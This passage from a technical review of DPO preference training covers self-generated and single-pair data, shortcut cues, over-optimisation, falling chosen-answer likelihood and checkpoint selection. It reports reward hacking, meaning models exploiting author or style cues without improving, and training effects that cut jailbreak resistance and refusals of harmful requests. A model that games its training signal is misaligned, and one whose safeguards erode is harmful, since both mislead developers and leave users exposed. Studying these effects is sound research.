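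One experiment used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with no preference training, on pairs of answers to about 265,000 questions. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the Tülu model before DPO, averaging 57.5 on eleven benchmarks against Tülu's 57.2. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which has answers from many strong models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

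GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 per cent of the labels assigned by model size, so they were fairly accurate. Replacing them with GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, so the wrong labels did little harm. In the pairs labelled by size, one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, as in the worst pairs in *More is Less*, yet training on them worked.

Another of their experiments used pairs closer to self-generated ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 questions, and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came without any chosen answers better than the model's own.

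Geng and colleagues also planted a cue by training a 3B Llama model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised training on the chosen answers lowered this to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number hardly changed. Geng and colleagues present this as support for their hypothesis, since the model went far beyond its examples in the intended direction. The result also shows the risk of shared cues, because DPO would do the same with a difference that nobody intended.

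They explain the successes with a simplified model in which the student (the model in training) and the two teachers (the models that write the answers) are linear classifiers. Each classifier is a vector, and α is the cosine of its angle with the ideal vector, so a better classifier has a higher α. Training moves the student by the difference between the two teachers. At first, this helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

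Here α_c and α_r belong to the better and the worse teacher, and α_0 to the student. s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If the student is right 80 per cent of the time and the teachers 70 and 60 per cent, then α_0, α_c and α_r are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and training helps if s is below about 0.12. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, errors in random directions would typically give an s of about 0.02, so weak teachers can nearly always improve a stronger student.

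The assumption of random directions is weak because two real models differ in systematic ways, some of which can be harmful. Geng and colleagues found a harmful difference in their own best run, where the average score on tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 for the original Tülu 3 data. They suspect that this is because Qwen 2.5 3B is itself easier to attack than the 1.5B model, so the pairs favoured the less safe model. This suggests another reading of the results in *More is Less*, which is that the model that writes the answers can pass on a real weakness as well as a superficial style.

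Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild* that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 have since trained it on such pairs, alongside pairs labelled by a judge. They also list problems with data details that researchers had not studied, including length bias and answers in which a model calls itself ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

### One pair of authors against many

Curci and colleagues tested whether the method works more widely. They took the questions from a preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model. In that dataset, many models had written the answers and a judge had labelled them. Curci and colleagues instead had a single pair of models rewrite all the answers, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. They tried five pairs of models, training each time for 1,000 updates with 128 answer pairs per update. The table shows the change in average score on seven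 benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Many authors, judge's labels | One pair of authors (mean of five pairs) | Nine authors, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The small OLMo 2 model for which the dataset was made gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 points on average when trained on answers from a single pair of models. An earlier round of preference training cannot explain this failure, because the model had received only supervised training beforehand, like the models that Geng and colleagues improved.

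Reward accuracy, by contrast, was higher for the single pairs. The difference averaged about 27 per cent across models, author pairs and learning rates. A model could therefore distinguish chosen from rejected answers more successfully in the single-pair data while gaining less from training on it. Curci and colleagues divide each implicit reward by the length of the answer, so their measure can differ slightly from ordinary reward accuracy.

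They take the gap as a sign of reward hacking, arguing that the questions and the difference in quality were the same in both settings. The claim about quality is doubtful, because changing which models write the answers changes the quality of the answers. Answers from a 32B model and a 0.6B model usually differ more in quality than two answers from a mixed pool. Larger differences in quality would also raise reward accuracy, and inconsistent labels from a judge would lower it on the original data. The small benchmark gains make the author cue a more plausible explanation, but the difference in reward accuracy alone does not show that the model used it.

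Their theory concerns features unrelated to quality. When the same two models write every pair of answers, the difference in how often each uses a feature is the same throughout the data, so the model being trained can learn the same shortcut from every pair. When many models write the answers, a feature that marks the chosen answer in one pair may mark the rejected answer in another, and the differences partly cancel. But a feature can still distinguish two models that use it equally often overall. Suppose the larger model, which writes the chosen answers, boxes its final result in 90 per cent of maths answers and 10 per cent of other answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If half the questions are maths, both models use boxes equally often, but a model that also considers the subject can pick the chosen answer 90 per cent of the time.

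Curci and colleagues looked for such cues by reducing answers to GSM8K problems to eleven style features, such as boxed results, bullet points and bold text. A linear classifier given only these features scored 83 per cent for an OLMo 2 pair and 100 per cent for another pair, chosen as an extreme case. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one, so chance is 50 per cent. The classifier's features are known, unlike the cue in *More is Less*, but the test covers only maths.

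Length was an obvious cue in some model pairs and absent in others. The larger model wrote the longer answer in 82 per cent of cases for one Qwen3 pair and 87 per cent for the Gemma pair, but in only 44 and 48 per cent for the two OLMo 2 pairs. Length does not appear to be the main problem, because only one of the OLMo 2 pairs did better than the Gemma pair. Averaged over the four models in the table, that OLMo 2 pair gained 0.95 points, the most of all five pairs, while the other gained 0.46, slightly less than the Gemma pair's 0.52.

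Curci and colleagues had nine models write the answers, rather than removing the style features and retraining, because the relevant features vary by subject. They sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on three of the seven benchmarks, and always used the answer from the higher tier as the chosen one. This recovered a little over a quarter of the average gap between the single pairs and the original data. Most of the improvement was on an instruction-following test, and Mistral-7B did not improve.

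The number of authors is thus probably a smaller part of the problem than the lack of a judge. But this experiment does not remove the author cue either. The higher-tier model's answer is always the chosen one, so a model that recognised all nine authors could still sort every pair correctly, though it would have to learn nine styles instead of two. To remove the cue completely, each author would have to write chosen and rejected answers equally often, which requires a judge or an answer key.

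It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with single pairs. They used different questions, answers from different authors and about twice as many pairs as Curci and colleagues. Curci and colleagues also found that high learning rates caused severe damage with single-pair data, and they extended their search down to 1 × 10^-8. Training at such a low rate may barely change the model, which would produce gains close to zero.

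### One model, several checkpoints

For self-generated pairs, it is safest to sample both answers from the same version of the model, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Differences between models then can't reveal which answer was chosen, so if reward accuracy still quickly reaches one, there must be another cause.

In repeated self-training, the two answers in a pair can come from different versions of the model, as when Qin and colleagues drew pairs from the samples of all rounds so far. If the chosen answer always came from the newest version and the rejected one from an older version, knowing which version wrote each answer would again be enough to tell which was chosen. The two versions are more alike than GPT-4o and a 7B model, but small differences spread over a few hundred tokens can still reveal which version wrote an answer.

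Drawing chosen and rejected answers from a mixed collection weakens the cue but does not remove it. Suppose half of the samples come from an old version of the model that is right 40 per cent of the time and half from a new version that is right 70 per cent of the time. The new version supplies 64 per cent of the correct answers and 33 per cent of the wrong ones. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn at random from these groups, a model that could perfectly recognise which version wrote an answer, but nothing else, would have a reward accuracy of about 65 per cent. This is well below one, but the cue would add to any others.

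Self-Explore's step-level pairs are a partial case of this, since two closely related models wrote most of the chosen and rejected text. A developer can avoid the problem by pairing only answers from the same model version. Samples from older versions can still add variety, because each version then writes as many chosen answers as rejected ones.

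## Training on after reward accuracy has reached one

Once every training pair has a positive margin, reward accuracy cannot rise any further, but the pairs still contribute to the gradient. A pair's weight, σ(-m), falls as its margin m grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. With further training, the margins grow, the model moves further from the reference model, and both answers in a pair may become less likely. The model's own answers improve during this time in some experiments and get worse in others.

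### Perfect training accuracy and better chat scores

The best evidence that perfect reward accuracy need not be cause for alarm comes from a chat model described in *Zephyr* (2023). Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models and scores from GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. After one pass over the pairs, accuracy on the training set was perfect, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. To their surprise, the model trained for three passes did best.

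| Training | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| Followed by one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Followed by three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's replies in short conversations. On AlpacaEval, the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2, it compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The longer run's gain of 4.5 points on AlpacaEval is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-pass and three-pass models come from separate runs, and the learning rate fell to zero at the end of each, so the first row of DPO results isn't a snapshot of the longer run. Still, training long after accuracy reached one clearly did not hurt these scores.

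These benchmarks could have missed some problems. GPT-4 had scored the training answers and then judged the results, so a model that had only learned GPT-4's preferences would do well. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours long answers, even incorrect ones, and models trained on its output. This version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length. Neither benchmark tests safety or contains much mathematics. Longer DPO training did lower the scores when the supervised stage had lasted more than one pass.

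### What the training log adds

Hugging Face's public description of the final model, *zephyr-7b-beta*, includes measurements taken every hundred updates. All except the training loss come from held-out pairs.

| | End of first pass | End of second pass | End of third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Held-out loss | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Held-out margin | 1.42 | 2.38 | 3.79 |
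| Implicit reward, chosen answers | -0.53 | -1.87 | -4.52 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answers | -1.96 | -4.24 | -8.31 |

The training loss fell in jumps. It was 0.50 at the last measurement in the first pass and 0.09 at the next one, early in the second pass, while the held-out loss barely moved. The same thing happened at the start of the third pass, when the training loss dropped from 0.13 to 0.02. Such jumps are a typical sign of memorising.

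The Zephyr result has limited relevance to self-generated pairs. Zephyr's reward accuracy became perfect because the model memorised its training pairs, which other models had written, whereas the fast saturation in ICON² came from a shared cue. The Zephyr result is good evidence that memorising pairs can be harmless for chat, but it is hardly any evidence about a model whose accuracy reaches one through a cue.

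The held-out loss ended at 0.75, which is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every pair a margin of zero. Yet about four in five held-out pairs had a positive margin, so the rest must have had strongly negative ones, and their average loss could have been as high as 3.4. The extra passes increased the size of the margins on held-out pairs but not the share that were positive. The logged held-out accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, so each was probably measured on just 64 pairs, and their swings between 70 and 88 per cent mean little. The other averages may come from equally few pairs, but their trends are much larger.

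### Quality that rises and then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a less comfortable pattern. They compared models by how far training had moved them, using the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

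One can estimate the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging how much the log-probability of each has risen. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the reference model chose evenly among 100 answers and the trained model always gives the same one of them, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Over-optimisation is when a model keeps moving away from the reference model while its answers stop improving or get worse.

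Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each size with seven values of beta and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which is zero for any pair with a margin above one. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a small beta, which lets the model move further from the reference model, did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and showed little or no decline with IPO. SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though it stops training on a pair once the margin passes one, so margins that grow without limit can't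 be the whole cause.

Each run made only one pass over the data, so the decline began before the model had seen any pair twice. Over-optimisation doesn't require the model to memorise pairs, and a developer who starts worrying about it only when training accuracy is perfect may be much too late.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, then quality follows

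$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b - 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. If R is the gain over the starting model, a run that reaches the second point has lost everything it gained. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape isn't well established.

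They also checked whether reward accuracy could be used to find the peak. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries, and the relationship disappeared within each model size. The training loss was no better a guide.

Length explained some of the over-optimisation. The length of an answer accounted for much more of the variation in its implicit reward in the weaker models than in the stronger ones. But a variant of DPO that corrects for length also over-optimised, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

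Zephyr's steady improvement is consistent with these results. The model was as large as the biggest Pythia model, it was trained with a beta of 0.1, and its judge had also labelled its training pairs. It may not have reached its peak.

### Holding the model back

Two studies from 2025 tried to prevent the decline. In the first, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on pairs of summaries labelled by a reward model and judged the results with the same reward model, so the labels were correct by definition. With a beta of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants still peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse, so bad labels cannot have caused the decline.

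Their explanation starts from the shape of the loss near a margin of zero:

$$-\log\sigma(m) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The second term rewards larger margins, and the third penalises margins that are far from zero in either direction. If the answers in the pairs come from the current model, the third term has on average the same effect as a penalty on KL divergence. But the pairs normally come from the starting model, so once training has changed the model, the penalty applies to answers it used to give rather than those it gives now. This also happens with self-generated pairs, although they match the model's distribution at the start. Sampling new pairs from the current model would solve this but take considerably more computing.

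Nguyen and colleagues reweight the old pairs instead. They multiply each pair's loss by the joint probability of its two answers under the trained model, divided by their joint probability under the reference model, and limit how large this weight can get. Suppose training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 25. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 2 and plain DPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.12. The new factor is e^(-30), or about one in ten trillion, so the pair has almost no influence on training. As both answers become rare in more and more pairs, training stops without anyone choosing a stopping point.

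On the summaries, this method kept improving or stayed level through two passes. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to the dataset's chosen ones in 74.0 per cent of comparisons, against 71.1 per cent for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the method scored 6.33 per cent and DPO scored 5.81, while another method designed to prevent over-optimisation scored 6.85. The gains over DPO are modest outside the setting where DPO did worst.

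*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead changes beta for each pair. During training, the method combines the token scores of the trained and reference models to estimate how the model would score the two answers if beta were slightly smaller or larger. It lowers beta for a pair if a smaller value would increase the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and raises beta if a larger value would. The pairs whose beta was raised had smaller margins on average, and a larger beta strengthens their gradient, so the method gives more weight to pairs that the model has not yet clearly separated.

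With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3 for DPO. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rates were 35.6 and 26.8. The DPO scores came from another paper, so the comparison is slightly less reliable. Lee and colleagues also ran each method themselves on Anthropic's dialogues, at several values of beta. Methods that regularly replace the reference model with a newer one moved further from the starting model and had lower win rates than Lee and colleagues' method at the same KL divergence. But stronger settings of Lee and colleagues' method raised both KL divergence and the win rate. A large distance from the reference model therefore doesn't prove that the model has been damaged, and how much the model has improved matters more.

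### How a margin can grow while both answers fade

Assuming the beta of 0.1 that Tunstall and colleagues give, the average log-probability of the held-out chosen answers had fallen by about 45 by the end of the Zephyr run, and that of the rejected answers by about 83. The margin grew because the log-probability of the rejected answers fell faster.

It may seem odd that a method which pushes chosen answers up can push them down. The reason is that the two answers share the model's parameters. Let h_c and h_r be the directions in which the parameters must move to raise the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answer fastest. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along h_c - h_r. Up to a common factor, the log-probabilities then change by

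$$\Delta_c = \|h_c\|^2 - h_c\cdot h_r, \qquad \Delta_r = h_c\cdot h_r - \|h_r\|^2$$

The chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's change is the squared length of h_c - h_r, so the margin always grows. The chosen answer still becomes less likely whenever h_c·h_r is larger than the squared length of h_c, which happens when h_c and h_r point in similar directions and h_r is longer. For example, if the squared lengths of h_c and h_r are 4 and 9 and h_c·h_r is 5, the chosen answer changes by -1 and the rejected one by -4.

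The lost probability can shift to a very bad answer. For example, the right answer to a question may be "No", and the training pair may have "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores each word by multiplying each of two internal values by the word's matching weight and adding the results, and that training can change only the internal values.

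| Answer | Weights | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2, 1 | -1 | 60% | 28% |
| Never (rejected) | 3, 0 | -3 | 39% | 2% |
| Yes (in no pair) | -3, 1 | +4 | 1% | 69% |

The quickest way to favour "No" over "Never" is to lower the first internal value and raise the second, here by 1 each. This makes "No" about 11 times as likely as "Never", up from 1.5 times. At a beta of 0.1 the margin is 0.2, and both reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are one. But the model now usually outputs "Yes", because the step that favours "No" over "Never" also makes negative words less likely overall.

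Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this shift in probability in a small artificial setting, where a network chooses one of three branches at each fork of a tree. They trained the network on a single preferred path and then on a single pair of paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both paths in the pair and moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the pair.

Some decline in the chosen answers is unavoidable, however. New answers sampled from the reference model have an average implicit reward of -β times the KL divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never negative. Any change to the model therefore makes the reference model's answers less likely on average. For self-generated pairs, suppose that half of these answers are good and half are bad, with an average margin of 2 between them. At a beta of 0.1, the good ones gain probability on average only if this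 KL divergence is below 10. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as chosen answers lost probability, then fell. They conclude that some loss may be necessary for improvement.

### Which pairs cause the loss

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) trace the fall in the chosen answer's probability to pairs of nearly identical answers. For example, two maths solutions might differ in a single number and have the same text after it. DPO pushes the probability of each later word up in the chosen solution and down in the rejected one, and the push is stronger when the model is less sure of the word. If a later word has a probability of 95 per cent after the right number and 80 per cent after the wrong one, the upward push is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.20. Because the two contexts are almost the same, both pushes act on nearly the same internal state,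 and the stronger downward push makes the word less likely in both solutions. Pal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that applies when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

For its whole-solution pairs, Self-Explore picked the wrong solution that differed most from the correct one, so this mechanism should be weaker in those pairs than in pairs drawn at random.

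Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the decline likelihood displacement and show that it depends on how similarly the model represents the two answers internally, so the answers needn't have similar wording. Their score for a pair has the same form as the condition above, but with the model's internal vectors in place of the gradients. It is the product of the two answers' vectors minus the squared length of the chosen answer's vector. In one experiment they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs in which both answers were often refusals. The share of harmful requests that it refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In most of these pairs, DPO was in effect training the model to prefer one refusal to another, such as "No" to "Never". Leaving out the pairs with the highest scores largely prevented the drop in refusals.

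*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss itself causes the three effects its title refers to: the probability of rejected answers drops drastically, the model degrades into suppressing answers generally, and probability disperses to answers outside the data. If we treat the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, π(y_c) and π(y_r), as the variables, the loss is π(y_c)/π(y_r) times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the chosen answer's. Once the rejected answer is 1,000 times less likely than the chosen one, a change in its probability affects the loss as much as a change 1,000 times larger in the chosen answer's.

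This describes the loss correctly but can't by itself explain why chosen answers become less likely. DPO pushes equally hard on the log-probabilities of both answers. If a model could adjust the score of each answer separately, a DPO step would always make the chosen answer more likely, as in Kim and colleagues' theorem. The chosen answer can lose probability only if the two answers share parameters, so the similarity that Pal and Razin and their colleagues describe is essential to the explanation.

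### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for keeping chosen answers probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added such a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}\right]$$

Here |y_c| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and α sets the strength of the new term, which is ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers. This term matters most once reward accuracy has reached one. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability has size βσ(-m), which shrinks as the margin m grows, while the new term's gradient stays at α/|y_c|. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and an answer of 100 tokens, the two are equal at a margin of about 2.2. At larger margins, the model mainly learns to imitate its own correct solutions.

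Pang and colleagues tested this on self-generated pairs. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the researchers used an answer key to separate the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. Before training, the model solved 55.6 per cent of the test problems. After one round, it solved 73.1 per cent with the added term and 61.8 per cent without it. Chosen solutions became more likely during training with the term and less likely without it. After four rounds with the term, the model solved 81.6 per cent of the test problems.

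Adding a supervised term doesn't help on every kind of data. Nguyen and colleagues tested DPO with a supervised term as a baseline. On Anthropic's dialogues it had a win rate of 66.5 per cent, against 71.1 for plain DPO, and it also scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The Zephyr experiments gave a similar result. When Tunstall and colleagues trained their model on UltraFeedback's top answers without DPO, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 85.65 to 78.54 per cent.

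A likely reason is that a chosen maths solution is correct, whereas a chosen chat answer is only better than the rejected one. Making a correct solution more probable is nearly always useful, but keeping a mediocre chat answer probable can prevent the model from moving to a better one. Most chat prompts also have so many good replies that no single one needs to stay probable.

### When to stop

A developer usually has to choose among several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training or from runs with different settings. Standard practice in other kinds of machine learning is to stop when the held-out loss is lowest. In the Zephyr log, the loss was lowest at update 400, a fifth of the way through the first pass, and the fully trained model that Tunstall and colleagues released had a much higher loss. They don't report chat scores for update 400, but the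 scores of the one-pass run suggest that stopping there would have been a mistake.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) proposes another signal, the sign of the chosen answers' implicit reward. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, acts as a customer-service agent that talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools, for instance to cancel a booking. The benchmark, tau2-bench, has 375 tasks from an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank, and checks whether the agent achieved the right result.

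Tang built the pairs from the model's own attempts. When a task had both a successful and a failed attempt, a program looked for where the two diverged. The next action in the successful attempt became the chosen answer, and the next action in the failed attempt became the rejected one. After removing pairs that conflicted with the benchmark's own record of correct actions, Tang had 161 pairs. He trained with 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of updates, and gives details for three of them.

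| Updates | Beta | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall score |
| 150 | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | -0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Collapse on banking tasks |
| 150 | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | -1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe losses on airline and shop tasks |

Anyone choosing a checkpoint by largest margin or highest reward accuracy would have picked the last one. Tang reports that across all 16 combinations, models improved on the benchmark when their chosen reward was positive and lost abilities when it was negative.

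The explanation is plausible, because in these tasks there may be only one or two right actions at a given point. When the chosen action becomes less likely, the probability it loses therefore probably goes to a wrong one. In this respect the tasks are much more like writing a maths solution than writing a chat reply.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model and one benchmark, and 13 of the 16 combinations have no published figures. The second run in the table differs from the first only in its 50 extra updates. With eight pairs per update, the first run had already gone through the data about five times, so the negative sign may just mean that training had gone on too long. The pairs also come from the same tasks as the test, so keeping the chosen actions probable directly helps on the test. The signal might be weaker on new tasks.

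Even the benefit of the best checkpoint is uncertain. Its average score was 0.355, compared with 0.338 before DPO, but Tang picked it because it had the highest score of the 16. The standard error of this 0.017 difference would be about 0.02 if the 375 tasks in three rounds were independent successes and failures. The collapses are better evidence, since the score on the banking tasks fell from about 0.06 before DPO to 0.01.

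The sign of the chosen reward doesn't work as a general stopping rule, because Zephyr's chat scores were best when its chosen reward was -4.52. The sign might still be useful where the chosen answer is verifiably right and has few good alternatives. Testing that would require a new model, tasks that weren't used to make the preference pairs, and a stopping rule fixed before anyone looked at the scores.

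## Reward accuracy on questions the model has not seen

Tang drew his training pairs and his test from the same tasks, so we can't tell from his scores how the model would do on new tasks. Much of the evidence on saturated reward accuracy has a similar limitation. "Generalisation" can mean at least three things here, and a model may generalise in one sense but not the others.

Suppose a developer makes ten pairs per question, trains on eight and holds out two. A model that has memorised the final answers will pass a test on the held-out pairs. Testing on pairs from unseen questions prevents memorised answers from helping, though the model can still use a cue that the training and test pairs share. Neither test measures the quality of what the trained model writes. To measure that, the developer has to have the model answer unseen questions and assess its answers with an answer key or a judge.

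### How a model can rank well and answer badly

Suppose a model solves half of all maths problems (the numbers here are invented). Its correct solutions are 8 lines long and its wrong ones 12, both on the training questions and on new ones. Once in 10,000 attempts, it instead writes a one-line guess, which is always wrong. Because of the difference in length, DPO lowers the log-probability of every solution by a fixed amount per line, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one.

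| | Before training | Penalty of 1 per line | Penalty of 1.5 per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, 8 lines | 50% | 80.8% | 12.1% |
| Wrong solution, 12 lines | 50% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Guess, 1 line | 0.01% | 17.7% | 87.9% |
| Margin of a typical pair (beta 0.1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Guesses are so rare before training that almost no pair contains one. Reward accuracy is therefore one in the last two columns, which cover held-out pairs and pairs from unseen questions. The model's own accuracy rises to 81 per cent and then falls to 12 per cent.

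A developer could catch this by sampling the test pairs from the trained model instead of the starting model. In the last column, nearly every such pair would contain a correct solution and a guess, and the margin would be -1.05. Reward accuracy on these pairs would already be about 8 per cent in the middle column, where the model is still better than at the start. So the check would indicate where training is heading, but not how good the answers are now.

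The opposite-prompt runs in ICON² are a milder case with real models. Their reward accuracy was near one on questions the model had not seen, but their length-controlled win rates hardly changed.

### Reward models with a separate scoring head

When Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to new kinds of data compared with an explicit reward model. An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra linear layer, the scoring head, which turns the internal representation of a question and its answer into a single number. Developers can train it on the same pairs and with the same loss as DPO, so that the two methods differ only in where the score comes from.

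Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 per cent, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most.

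A new dataset changes both the questions and the style of answer, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately, using the smaller Gemma model. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, models trained on UltraFeedback ranked new answers by Llama-3-8B to UltraFeedback's prompts. The explicit model did better on both.

A gap of a few per cent matters more when developers use the implicit reward to label the next round of self-generated pairs. Lin and colleagues also tested this with the smaller Gemma model. One round of DPO on UltraFeedback raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent. Two more rounds on the model's own answers raised it to 13.9 per cent when the explicit reward model labelled the pairs, but only to 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward was used.

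### The same meaning in different words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to wording. Let e be the internal representation of some answer, and e_c and e_r those of the chosen and the rejected answer in a training pair. If training changes only the scoring head, one step on that pair changes the explicit reward of the other answer by

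$$\Delta r \;\propto\; e\cdot(e_c - e_r)$$

These representations largely encode meaning, so a reworded version of the chosen answer gains reward along with the original. The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answer uses. Where two words would fit in the same place, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

This competition can reverse a preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some point in an agreeing answer the model gives the chosen word a probability of 60 per cent, a synonym 30 and everything else 10. If training raises the chosen word to 80 per cent and the rest shrink in proportion, the synonym drops to 15. At the matching point in a disagreeing answer, training lowers the rejected word from 60 to 20 per cent, and its synonym rises from 30 to 60. At a beta of 0.1, a pair made of the two synonyms then has a margin of about -0.14,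 although it means the same as the training pair.

Razin and colleagues found almost exactly this in an experiment with four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time.

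They also prove that, in a simplified case where the representations stay fixed and every answer is a single token, training never changes the margin between two tokens that appear in no training pair. The margin stays at zero, and since their measure gives half credit for ties, accuracy on such pairs is 50 per cent however long training lasts. A scoring head can rank the same two tokens correctly if their representations differ in the right direction.

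Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two real datasets, UltraFeedback for chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
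| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

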